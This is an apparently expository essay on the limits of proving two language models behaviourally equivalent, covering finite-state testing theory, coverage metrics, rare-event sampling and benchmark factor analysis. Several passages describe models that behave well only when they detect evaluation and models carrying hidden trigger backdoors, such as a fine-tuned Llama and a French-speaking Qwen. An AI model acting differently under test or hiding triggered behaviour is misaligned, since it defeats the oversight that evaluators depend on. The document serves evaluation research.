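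The differences between traces, failures and bisimulation disappear for language models. The probabilities for a model's next token depend only on the text so far, so each visible token leads to exactly one next state, as in a deterministic machine. If two models give every complete reply the same probability, they must also agree at each step, because the probability of a token after some text is the probability of the text with the token divided by the probability of the text without it.

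They return when part of the text is hidden, and many current models write reasoning that users do not see. Suppose a user asks a model to think of an animal without naming it, then asks which animal it was. Model A picks an animal, say a fox, and keeps it in a hidden note. Model B writes nothing down and generates an animal only when the user asks which one it was. If both models produce foxes, horses and owls equally often, a tester who has each conversation only once cannot tell them apart. A tester who copies the conversation after the first message and asks the final question twenty times will get "fox" every time from A and a mixture of animals from B, just as with drinks machines R and S. A developer can read the hidden text and doesn't need to do this, but an outside evaluator may not have that access.

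Fine-tuning fits none of the rows in the table, because it changes the model itself, whereas a context in Morris's sense runs a piece of code without inspecting or altering it. If testers could compare the parameters directly and count any difference, only identical copies would be equivalent, and the notion would be useless. Fine-tuning is a less strict test, since testers alter the parameters and then compare only behaviour. It can still distinguish two models that behave the same on every prompt, such as the pair in which one has a spare block of parameters switched off. Whether this matters depends on who can fine-tune the model. A and B might be equivalent for the public, who can only send prompts, but different for the company's engineers or for someone who steals the parameters.

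*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. It examines whether tests can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in every situation. The paper treats an evaluation as a finite set of interaction histories, and each hypothesis about a model as a rule that gives probabilities of actions after any history. A rule may also depend on a signal, z, that carries some information about whether an evaluation is under way. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they give the same probabilities to everything the evaluator could observe.

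The paper illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. Another depends on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut elsewhere. All three cross safely in every test layout, but they behave differently in the layouts that represent real use, where guardrails are present only half the time.

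Santos-Grueiro's main theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of histories, that the possible rules include some that depend on z, and that two of the rules agree on every tested history but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test within that evaluation can tell those two rules apart. Santos-Grueiro proves this by writing the probability of each tested history as a product of a rule's action probabilities, averaged over z. Every factor is the same under both rules, so the probability of the history is too.

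That conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, which supplies two rules that agree on the tests and differ elsewhere, whereas Moore had to construct his second machine. Santos-Grueiro shows that such models can exist by fine-tuning a small Llama model to behave differently depending on whether the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The paper describes the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility result. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to norms, so it applies equally to a hidden ability. It also doesn't require a model to recognise that someone is testing it. The agent that needs guardrails fails because the tests all had a feature that real use lacks.

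The paper's bound on the size of the difference is more informative. Suppose a model is equally likely to be under evaluation or in ordinary use, and let I be the information, in nats, that everything it observes carries about which of the two it is in. Then the total variation distance between its behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the distance is at most 0.1, so no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in use than under evaluation. If the model's observations always reveal the setting, I is about 0.69 and the formula gives 1.18, which rules nothing out because a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. These observations include the prompts, and an evaluation made of exam questions is easy to tell from ordinary use even if nobody labels it. The bound is therefore useful only to a developer whose test prompts closely resemble real ones.

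The analogy with computer science is strongest for definitions and for negative results such as Moore's. It is weaker for positive results, because the methods for proving two programs equivalent rely on code that people can read and reason about, and people can't read a model's parameters that way. The classical notions also require exact equality, which two separately trained models will almost never have. Equality within a margin is more realistic, but it allows small differences to add up over successive versions.

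Moore's theorem also allows the second machine to be any machine, whereas a developer knows that B has the same architecture as A and knows the data used to train B from A. Santos-Grueiro's argument likewise applies only where nothing else determines what a model does outside the tests. How much the developer's knowledge rules out depends mainly on the training data. The French-speaking Qwen model differed from its ordinary counterpart only in a small number of training examples.

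## When a finite set of tests can settle equivalence

Moore's proof works by building a second machine that differs from the first only after the tests are over. A tester who has good reason to rule out such machines can prove equivalence with a finite number of tests. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses the term fault domain for the set of machines that the tester has not ruled out. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes the suite is equivalent to the original. The strength of the proof therefore depends on the tester's reasons for choosing that fault domain.

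### A limit on the number of states

Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently worked out how to construct a complete suite when the tester knows the maximum number of states the second machine can have. To use their procedure, the W-method, the tester needs a full description of the original machine but can test the second without seeing inside it, as long as it can be reset between tests.

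In an example adapted from Vaandrager and Melse, a turnstile starts locked, and a coin unlocks it without any visible response. If someone pushes the bar while the turnstile is locked, it displays "locked". If it is unlocked, a push makes it display "free", let one person through and lock again. The turnstile has two states, and a single push shows which one it was in.

Each test in the W-method has three parts. The first brings the machine to a known state, which takes no input for the locked state and one coin for the unlocked state. The second is one arbitrary input. The third is a sequence that tells the states apart, here a single push. For a replacement turnstile with at most two states, this gives three tests, once we drop those that are the beginning of a longer one:

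- push, push
- coin, push, push
- coin, coin, push

If the replacement gives the right responses, it displays "locked" on the first push and "free" on a push after one coin, so it has at least two states. If it can have no more than two, the tester has found them all. The other steps show which state each input leads to. The tester now has the complete diagram of the replacement, so the two turnstiles must agree on every sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

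A faulty turnstile that remembers a second coin and lets two people through would pass all three tests, because it has three states. If the tester allows for three states, the W-method puts each pair of inputs, rather than each individual input, in the middle of a test. This gives six tests, including coin, coin, push, push. On the two pushes, the original displays "free" and then "locked", while the faulty one displays "free" twice.

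*Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an upper bound of n² × p^(m−n+1) tests, where n is the number of states in the original, m is the number allowed in the replacement, and p is the number of possible inputs. For the turnstile, the bound is 8 tests with no extra states and 16 with one, and each further state doubles it. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of extra states measures how uncertain the tester is about the sealed box, and the exponential growth is unavoidable.

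### A lock with a six-digit code

Suppose keypad A displays "no" after every digit. It needs only one state. Keypad B also displays "no", except that it opens when the last six digits entered match its code. B needs six states to track how many digits of the code have arrived, from 0 to 5. With n = 1, m = 6 and p = 10, the formula gives 10⁶ tests, one for each possible code. A suite that left out any code could not distinguish A from the six-state lock that opens only for that code.

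A tester who tries 100,000 different codes, a tenth of the total, has a 90% chance of missing the right one if all codes are equally likely. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 950,000 codes. The first 100,000 refusals are weak evidence that the keypad is not a lock at all. A tester who initially thought there was a 50% chance that it was a lock would lower that only to about 47%.

Knowing how the lock was made can help much more than extra tests. If the factory sets every code to a date written as day, month and year, only about 36,500 codes are possible. Trying them all settles the question, as long as the factory really does this.

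In practice, testers rarely know a small limit on the number of states. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They instead assume that every state of the second machine is within k inputs of a situation the tester already knows how to reach, and they prove that the suites from several standard methods, including the W-method, are complete under this assumption too. The six turnstile tests therefore also settle equivalence for a replacement with five states, if each is at most one input away from the starting state or the state after one coin. This doesn't help with the lock, because its state after five digits is five inputs from the start, and the tester still needs a million tests.

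### Groups of similar inputs

Most software testers divide the possible inputs into groups and try one or two from each, rather than counting states. Gaudel's *Testing can be formal, too* (1995) makes the assumptions behind this practice explicit. It starts from a formal specification, a list of equations that a program must satisfy. The exhaustive test set consists of every equation with every possible value filled in, and is generally infinite. The tester can make it finite only by assuming something about the program.

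A uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that a program that is correct for one input in a group is correct for all of them. Suppose a program should charge £5 for parcels up to 2 kg and £9 for heavier ones. A tester who assumes uniformity within each price band needs two tests, say 1 kg and 3 kg. If the programmer wrote "less than 2" instead of "2 or less", both tests pass, but a parcel of exactly 2 kg is charged £9 instead of £5. The tester could catch this error by making 2 kg its own group, which weakens the assumption but requires a third test.

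A regularity hypothesis is the assumption that if a program is correct for every input up to a certain size, it is also correct for larger ones. Relying on this, a tester might try a sorting program only on all lists of up to five items. But many sorting programs use one procedure for short lists and another for long ones, and these tests would never run the second. Gaudel reports that Marc Phalippou, in a thesis on testing telecommunication systems, found that most methods for generating tests from automata rely on regularity. In the W-method, regularity follows from the limit on the number of states, so a tester who can justify that limit doesn't need to assume regularity separately.

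Gaudel argues that nobody should present a set of tests without the hypotheses that go with it, and calls the pair a testing context. A context is valid if, given the hypotheses, every program that passes the tests is correct. A tester can build a valid context by assuming almost nothing and running the exhaustive set, or by assuming that the program is correct and running no tests. Useful testing is between these extremes, and stronger hypotheses generally allow fewer tests.

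Researchers tried the approach on software for an automatic subway. For the module that controls door opening, which had 25 equations, a standard choice of groups led to 254 tests. Of these, 230 concerned the emergency stop, and some combined conditions that the certification process had not yet covered. In the speed-control module, one equation set the speed limit to the lowest of four values, and the same choice of groups would have required 25,920 tests for that equation. The researchers avoided most of them because once one value is the lowest, the order of the other three doesn't matter. They could do this because the specification defined what the program should do with the values.

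In slides from a later talk, Gaudel (2017) wrote that if the system under test could be "any demonic system", there would be no sensible way of testing it. Some assumptions are safe enough to make, and testers can check others in other ways, such as analysing the program's code or using what they know about its environment.

### Checking a suite with deliberate faults

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects small changes to a program. The tester makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small alteration, such as "and" in place of "or", and runs the suite on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. If a mutant passes every test, either the suite has a gap or the alteration doesn't affect the program's behaviour, and it can be hard to tell which.

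Gaudel describes such a check on a small piece of software from a nuclear safety shutdown system. A team had made 1,345 mutants of it for earlier work. Gaudel's colleagues used the same hypotheses to produce five suites of 282 tests each, choosing different inputs from the groups for each suite. The suites detected between 96.5% and 97.8% of the mutants, more than a method based on covering every path through the code. The choice of input within a group made little difference, as we would expect if the uniformity hypotheses were roughly right. However, between 29 and 47 mutants passed each suite.

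Developers could do the same with language models by training copies of model A to gain or lose particular abilities and checking whether the evaluation suite detects the change. The French-speaking Qwen model was in effect a mutant that an ordinary suite would miss. The result depends on which mutants the developer thinks of. Mutation testing of ordinary software assumes that programmers make small mistakes, and that tests that detect simple faults also detect most complicated ones. There is less reason to expect these assumptions to hold for training, which changes millions or billions of parameters at once.

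### The argument for language models

A coverage argument that models A and B are equivalent needs three premises:

1. On every prompt in the suite, A and B have the same output distribution.
2. Every prompt that anyone might send belongs to one of a finite number of groups, and the suite contains at least one prompt from each group.
3. If A and B have the same output distribution on one prompt in a group, they have the same output distribution on every prompt in that group.

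It follows that A and B behave the same on every prompt. This argument doesn't cover abilities that appear only after fine-tuning.

With enough samples, a developer can check the first premise to within a margin. The second is easy to satisfy by putting all prompts in a single group, but the third then becomes very hard to believe. It becomes more plausible as the groups get narrower, but narrower groups require a larger test suite.

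The third premise is weaker than it may seem, because it concerns only the difference between the models. Both models might write much better poems about the sea than about tax law, and the premise would still hold for a group containing all requests for poems, as long as B's poems varied in the same way as A's. Because A is the standard, nobody has to decide what a correct reply is, either. But A provides nothing like the subway's equations, which the testers used to decide where to divide the inputs. If the developer groups prompts by subject, a cooking question with the French model's trigger string before it probably ends up with the other cooking questions.

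Counting each possible text so far as one of a model's states does limit the number of states, but the limit is too large to be useful. With the same vocabulary of 100,000 tokens as before and room for 200,000 tokens of context, there are about 100,000^200,000, or 10^1,000,000, possible prompts. Leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much. If only four tokens made sense at each point, there would still be about 10⁶⁰ sensible prompts of 100 tokens.

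Another candidate is the size of the network. If B has the same architecture as A, it is one of a finite number of possible models, so some finite suite can distinguish A from every model that is not equivalent to it. But that suite may be too large to run. The French-speaking Qwen model had the same architecture as its ordinary counterpart, and if similar training could make any string of six tokens into a trigger, a complete suite would have to include all 10³⁰ of them, just as the suite for the keypad had to include every code.

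The most promising candidate is probably the developer's knowledge of how B was made, which rules out many possible models much as the factory's habits rule out most codes. To get a complete test suite from this knowledge, the developer would need a theorem about which changes a given round of training can produce, and no such theorem appears to exist.

Coverage arguments work when people can send so few different prompts that all of them can be tested. Suppose a company uses a model only to sort forms with twelve tick boxes and no space for free text. There are 4,096 possible forms, so the company can compare models A and B on every one. If it later adds a comment box, those tests no longer cover every possible form.

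### Neuron coverage

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the network. Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never reaches. This measure is nearly useless for neural networks, because almost any input runs the same code and only the numbers differ. A neuron is a unit in the network that computes one number from its inputs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose number exceeds a threshold on at least one test. On three networks that recognise handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

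A developer could use this in the third premise by assuming that A and B agree everywhere if they agree on a suite that covers all the neurons. But two prompts could cover all the neurons if one activated half of them and the other activated the rest. A thousand neurons that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and a hidden ability may depend on a single combination. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% coverage, and adds that further testing can still find unusual behaviour. How quickly coverage rises depends on the network and the threshold, since 10,000 images did not reach full coverage for the digit networks.

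Other criteria are finer, such as one described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which records the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides it into k sections, and measures how many of them the tests reach. But *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) questioned whether higher coverage under such criteria is correlated with a more robust network.

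Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on language models, including Llama-2 and several older ones. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly. They then added either 5,000 slightly altered inputs that the model still got right, or 5,000 that it now got wrong. For instance, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question did not affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. If a criterion helps to find errors, its value should rise more when the inputs that the model got wrong are added.

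Coverage rose by only about 0.3 percentage points more with inputs that caused errors than with harmless ones. This was partly because coverage on the simplest criterion had little room to rise. At a low threshold, the original inputs already covered 96.6% of Llama-2's neurons and all of the neurons in BERT, an older Google model. For several criteria the difference was statistically significant but too small to be of much use. The criteria were better at measuring variety, since coverage generally rose when the inputs were more spread out or more evenly balanced across categories. Ren and colleagues concluded that the criteria work for assessing simple diversity but are largely a placebo for revealing errors.

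### Coverage criteria for language models

Similarly, a suite of harmful requests used for safety testing can grow without testing anything new. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding reworded versions of existing questions raised coverage by 2.8% to 33%, depending on the criterion. In *RACC* (2026), Wei, Zhang and colleagues added harmless requests to two collections of harmful ones, and average coverage across five neuron-based criteria rose by 21.6% for one collection and 43.3% for the other.

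Wei and colleagues designed RACC to ignore such additions. They give the model 100 harmful requests, record the activity in its middle layers, and find the 64 directions along which that activity varies most. They then measure how far a suite's prompts move this activity along each direction, and in what combinations. On the first collection, adding the harmless requests raised this measure by 0.8%. On the second, adding prompts that had got past the model's safeguards raised it by 17.9%, while the neuron-based criteria rose by 12.9%. The tests used three models with about 7 billion parameters each, which are small by current standards.

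RACC is useful for choosing safety tests, but a claim that A and B behave the same on all prompts also requires testing harmless prompts and rewordings. Rewordings matter because models can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, as Faghih and colleagues showed. RACC also measures coverage only along directions that appeared in the 100 requests, so it may not register a kind of harm that those requests did not include.

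Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, tried to cover a much wider range of subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Another program labeled each feature. They ran ten common benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly the questions activated each concept.

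A few concepts accounted for much of the activity, including one labelled as discussions of English Premier League football, especially Manchester teams. Concepts about the assistant itself, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks it to roleplay, were among the least covered. The ten benchmarks did not cover 314 concepts at all, about 1% of the total, including some about the law. A developer can write tests for these missing concepts.

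Tests that cover the other 99% of concepts can still miss abilities. A concept counts as missing only if its average activation is almost zero, so one that barely appears in the tests counts as covered. An ability such as writing a convincing legal threat in a particular dialect may need several concepts together, and tests that cover each concept may not cover the combination. The dictionary for Llama has more than 45,000 concepts, which makes about a billion pairs. Bohacek and colleagues note that their method can find gaps only for concepts in the dictionary. If a developer builds the dictionary from model A, an ability that B has gained since then may not have an entry.

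## Rare behaviours and how many samples it takes to see them

A coverage argument requires dividing prompts into groups, and nobody knows a reliable way to do that for a language model. Random sampling avoids the problem. A developer who picks prompts at random from those that people actually send can also draw conclusions about the prompts left out, because the selection did not favour any of them. The developer can infer an upper limit on how often model B does something, but cannot guarantee that B never does it.

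### The rule of three

Suppose B does something, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, in a fraction r of its replies. One random sample misses the behaviour with probability 1 − r, so n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, e^(−rn) must be no more than 0.05. This means rn must be at least ln 20, or about 3, so the tester needs about 3/r samples.

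If model B shows a behaviour once in 10,000 replies on average, a tester needs an average of 10,000 samples to see it. A test of 10,000 samples still has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 samples, and reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the rate when the tester never sees the behaviour. If B's rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of not seeing the behaviour in n samples, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. After 100,000 samples without the behaviour, the limit is 3 in 100,000. If people then use B a billion times, it could still show the behaviour 30,000 times.

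Two clean runs are also weak evidence that A and B are equivalent. Suppose A misbehaves once in a million replies and B once in 50,000. If the developer takes 10,000 samples from each, there is an 81% chance that neither model misbehaves, in which case the results match exactly and fall within any equivalence margin. Over a billion uses, A would misbehave about 1,000 times and B about 20,000 times.

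The rule holds only if the tester recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If a grader notices only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also applies to only one behaviour at a time. Suppose B has a thousand new bad behaviours, each with a rate of one in a million. A test of 3,000 samples would probably show at least one of them, but even a million samples would miss about 370.

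### Ten thousand replies to the same request

A behaviour can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because it is an unusual reply to a common prompt. Most tests sample one reply per prompt, so they rarely catch unusual replies.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests when they always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

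Another model judged the replies, and its mistakes add up over so many attempts. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% with the same judge, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the rise, unless the judge makes many more mistakes with some models than with others.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose B gives a certain harmful reply with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered model gives it with probability 1 in 5. The tester counts each such reply from the altered model as 0.0005 of a reply, the ratio of the two probabilities. About 100 of 500 samples will be that reply, and together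 they count as 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, which matches B's original probability. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples from B would contain no such reply 95% of the time.

This method matched the brute-force estimates with 10–20 times fewer samples. It requires access to B's internals and to the probabilities of its tokens, which developers have but most outside testers lack. The altered model also has to produce the same kinds of harmful reply as B. If it almost never produces one of those kinds, the estimate will usually be too low. The tester must also know which behaviour to look for.

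Angell and colleagues also found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be far off for a very similar one.

### Forecasting from small tests

Estimating how often rare prompts cause a behaviour is harder still. Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* for rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They estimated how often prompts made a particular token the model's most likely next token, using models with only one to four layers, far fewer than commercial models have.

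One existing method searches for prompts that cause the event and corrects for how unusual those prompts are. For the rarest events it often found no such prompts, and so returned an estimate of zero. If it returns zero for both A and B, the search may have failed both times. Another method records the model's internal activity on many prompts, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This tended to overestimate the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu instead broke each rare event into a series of more common steps, so that a 1-in-a-billion event might become nine steps that each happen 1 time in 10. Their method often did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the recombining method did better when underestimates counted as much worse.

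*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a few hundred test prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt among tens of thousands is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The method estimates the probability that each test prompt produces the behaviour, which is often tiny but not zero, and then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities. For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with probability at least 10⁻², and 1 in 1,000 with probability at least 10⁻¹. The exponent has halved, from −2 to −1. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^(−0.5), or 32%, and 1 in 100,000 at least 10^(−0.25), or 56%.

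They tested this mainly on requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the result for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error was a factor of about 50.

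Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. The typical error was only a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

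Forecasts like these are more useful for comparing A and B than two clean runs, because they can show that B's worst prompts get worse faster than A's as the sample grows. But with errors this large they could easily miss a fivefold difference, and they cover only behaviours that someone has thought to measure. Jones and colleagues also forecast to at most a thousand times the size of their tests, whereas people send leading models billions of prompts a day. At that scale, events that testers had almost no chance of seeing will happen regularly, according to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026).

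### When users send different prompts

The forecasts and the 3/n rule both assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. Suppose B gives bad advice on a kind of question that makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts but 1 in 100 real ones. A test of 100,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing the problem. When that happens, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 30,000 cases in a billion uses, but there will be about ten million.

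A developer can correct for this only if they know roughly how different the two distributions are. If no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in real use as in testing, B's rate in use is at most k times its rate in testing, and the limit becomes 3k/n. In the example k is 1,000, so 100,000 clean samples show only that the rate is below 3%. If people send a kind of prompt that the tests never include, this method gives no limit.

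Testers can rerun on B the prompts that users sent to A. These are much closer to real use than exam questions, but they may differ from the prompts B will receive. People may give B harder tasks if they think it is better, attackers will adapt to it, and in a long conversation the user's later messages depend on what A said earlier. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

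*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint from February, calculates how wrong a tester can be when estimating a model's harm in real use from m random test prompts. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain trigger prompts. Triggers make up a share ε of test prompts and a larger share δ of real ones. Harm is measured from 0 to 1, and on a trigger the unsafe model does L more harm than the safe one.

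With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, the tests include no triggers. The tester then has the same evidence for both models, although their true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so any estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 on average across the two. Srivastava's proof is slightly looser and gives half this amount. For at least one of the models, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With L = 1 and 10,000 test prompts, as in the example, this is 0.23 percentage points when the true harm rate is either 0 or 1%.

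This result is sound, but much of it follows from the assumption, which Santos-Grueiro's theorem also makes, that the two models agree perfectly outside the triggers. Real fine-tuning makes small changes to ordinary replies, and a tester might notice them. Srivastava acknowledges that the worst-case models in the proofs may not resemble typical trained models.

A tester may also choose each prompt in light of earlier replies. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible prompts, so that whatever the tester chooses has the same chance ε of being a trigger. The expected error is then at least

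(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this is about 2 in a million, a thousand times smaller than the bound for random testing. The formula contains ε and not δ because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, no more common in real use than in testing, so it does not account for a difference between the two. Real triggers also tend to have something in common, such as a language or a subject, so a tester who gets one strange reply can try similar prompts. The preprint extends the result to models that differ only partly on triggers, but the extended formula gives zero when the models differ completely on them, which contradicts the original bound. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two models can also differ in ways that no efficient tester will find from outside.

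Srivastava argues that a tester with access to the model's internal activity can avoid these limits by using a probe, a classifier that reads this activity and indicates whether a prompt is a trigger. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other prompts, the preprint's formula requires about 1.5 million test prompts, and as many from real use, to estimate the harm to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. But a tester can get the same precision without a probe by grading about 18,000 replies to prompts from real use.

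The preprint's correction for the probe's mistakes also appears to be wrong. If triggers make up 1% of real use, and the model always does harm on them and never otherwise, then with the same probe the formula gives a rate of harm on triggers of about 9%, when it should be 100%. This theorem doesn't establish that access to a model's internals helps testers, though it may well help them.

### Software that must almost never fail

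Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The limit excluded software faults, and the industry's guidelines for aircraft software set no equivalent limit because no available method could check one with enough confidence.

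Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failures. In general, the probability of another s hours without a failure is t/(t + s). By the same formula, a language model that had given 100,000 replies without a failure would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a billion more without one.

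Having no opinion here means treating every failure rate as equally likely, so it gives no weight to the possibility that the rate is exactly zero. A developer with good reason to think that B cannot misbehave can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the reason, not the tests. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million hours without failing. That person essentially has to believe this before testing begins.

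Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software for very rare failures. If the probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy of the software for that long would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

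Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. A program that gets one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, would take only 16 days to test. Language models partly fit this description. A developer can run many copies at once, and one conversation usually doesn't affect another, so millions of test prompts are affordable. But showing that a behaviour's rate is below one in a billion takes three billion samples, which is as many prompts as users might send in a day or two. Someone also has to check the answers, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often makes testing slower than real use. Long tasks are expensive to repeat as well. If one run of an AI agent costs $10, the 30,000 runs needed to catch a 1-in-10,000 behaviour cost $300,000.

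B may not inherit A's good record, even though B is only a modified A. Littlewood and Strigini discussed the same problem in software. Engineers often build trust in a product by changing one part at a time, which works when the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. In some large programs, however, the evidence suggested that after many repairs the next one was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Testers had to run the program for a long time again to be confident that a repair had introduced no new fault. Nobody fully understands how a language model's parameters interact, so A's record is probably even weaker evidence about B than a program's record is about its repaired version.

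The developer's own record helps a little. If all n previous uses of a method succeeded, and we start with no opinion about how often it works, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last ten updates were all as safe as the models they replaced could estimate an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will be too. This assumes that the updates were similar to one another, and that someone would have noticed if one had gone wrong.

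Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate the reliability that aircraft required, even by combining all these kinds of evidence. One alternative was to design the surrounding system so that safety did not depend on that level of reliability. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms. A developer who took the same approach would assume that B will sometimes do things that never appeared in testing, and would have an independent system check B's replies.

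## Predicting untested abilities from tested ones

By sampling a model's answers, a developer learns about the kinds of prompt they tried, but doesn't use what people know about other models. Many language models have been tested on the same benchmarks, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, agreed nearly as well (0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (0.79). People's abilities are also correlated, but less strongly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human cognitive tests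 at 0.45 to 0.50.

This gives the developer a good reply to a sceptic. If models A and B match on forty benchmarks, they will probably be close on the forty-first, and the developer can predict this without dividing all possible prompts into groups. It is harder to predict how close they will be.

### One number per model

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It looks for a few numbers per model, called factors, that reproduce the whole table as closely as possible. With a single factor, the predicted score is

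benchmark's average + loading × model's factor score.

A benchmark's loading is how many points its scores rise when the factor rises by one standard deviation. If a benchmark has an average score of 50 and a loading of 18, a model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 68. If the model scores 61, the 7-point shortfall is its residual, which may be a real weakness or noise.

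If scores on this benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, their variance is 400. The factor accounts for 18² = 324 of that, or 81%, and the residuals account for the rest. Principal component analysis is a similar method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. The studies below use one of these two methods.

### How far apart two matched models can be

Suppose scores on a new benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and one factor explains 80% of the variance. The residuals then have a variance of 0.2 × 400 = 80. If models A and B have equal factor scores, their predicted scores are the same, and their actual scores differ only by their residuals. If the residuals are independent, their variances add up to 160, so the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of √160, or about 12.6 points.

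The difference between two randomly chosen models would have a standard deviation of 28.3 points, so knowing that the factor scores match more than halves the uncertainty, but this is far from showing that the models are equivalent. If the residuals are normally distributed, A and B have a 43% chance of differing by more than 10 points on the new benchmark, and only a 19% chance of agreeing to within 3. Over ten new benchmarks, there is about a 70% chance that they differ by more than 20 points on at least one. The gaps of 7 to 10 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which tied on the Intelligence Index, are unremarkable by this standard.

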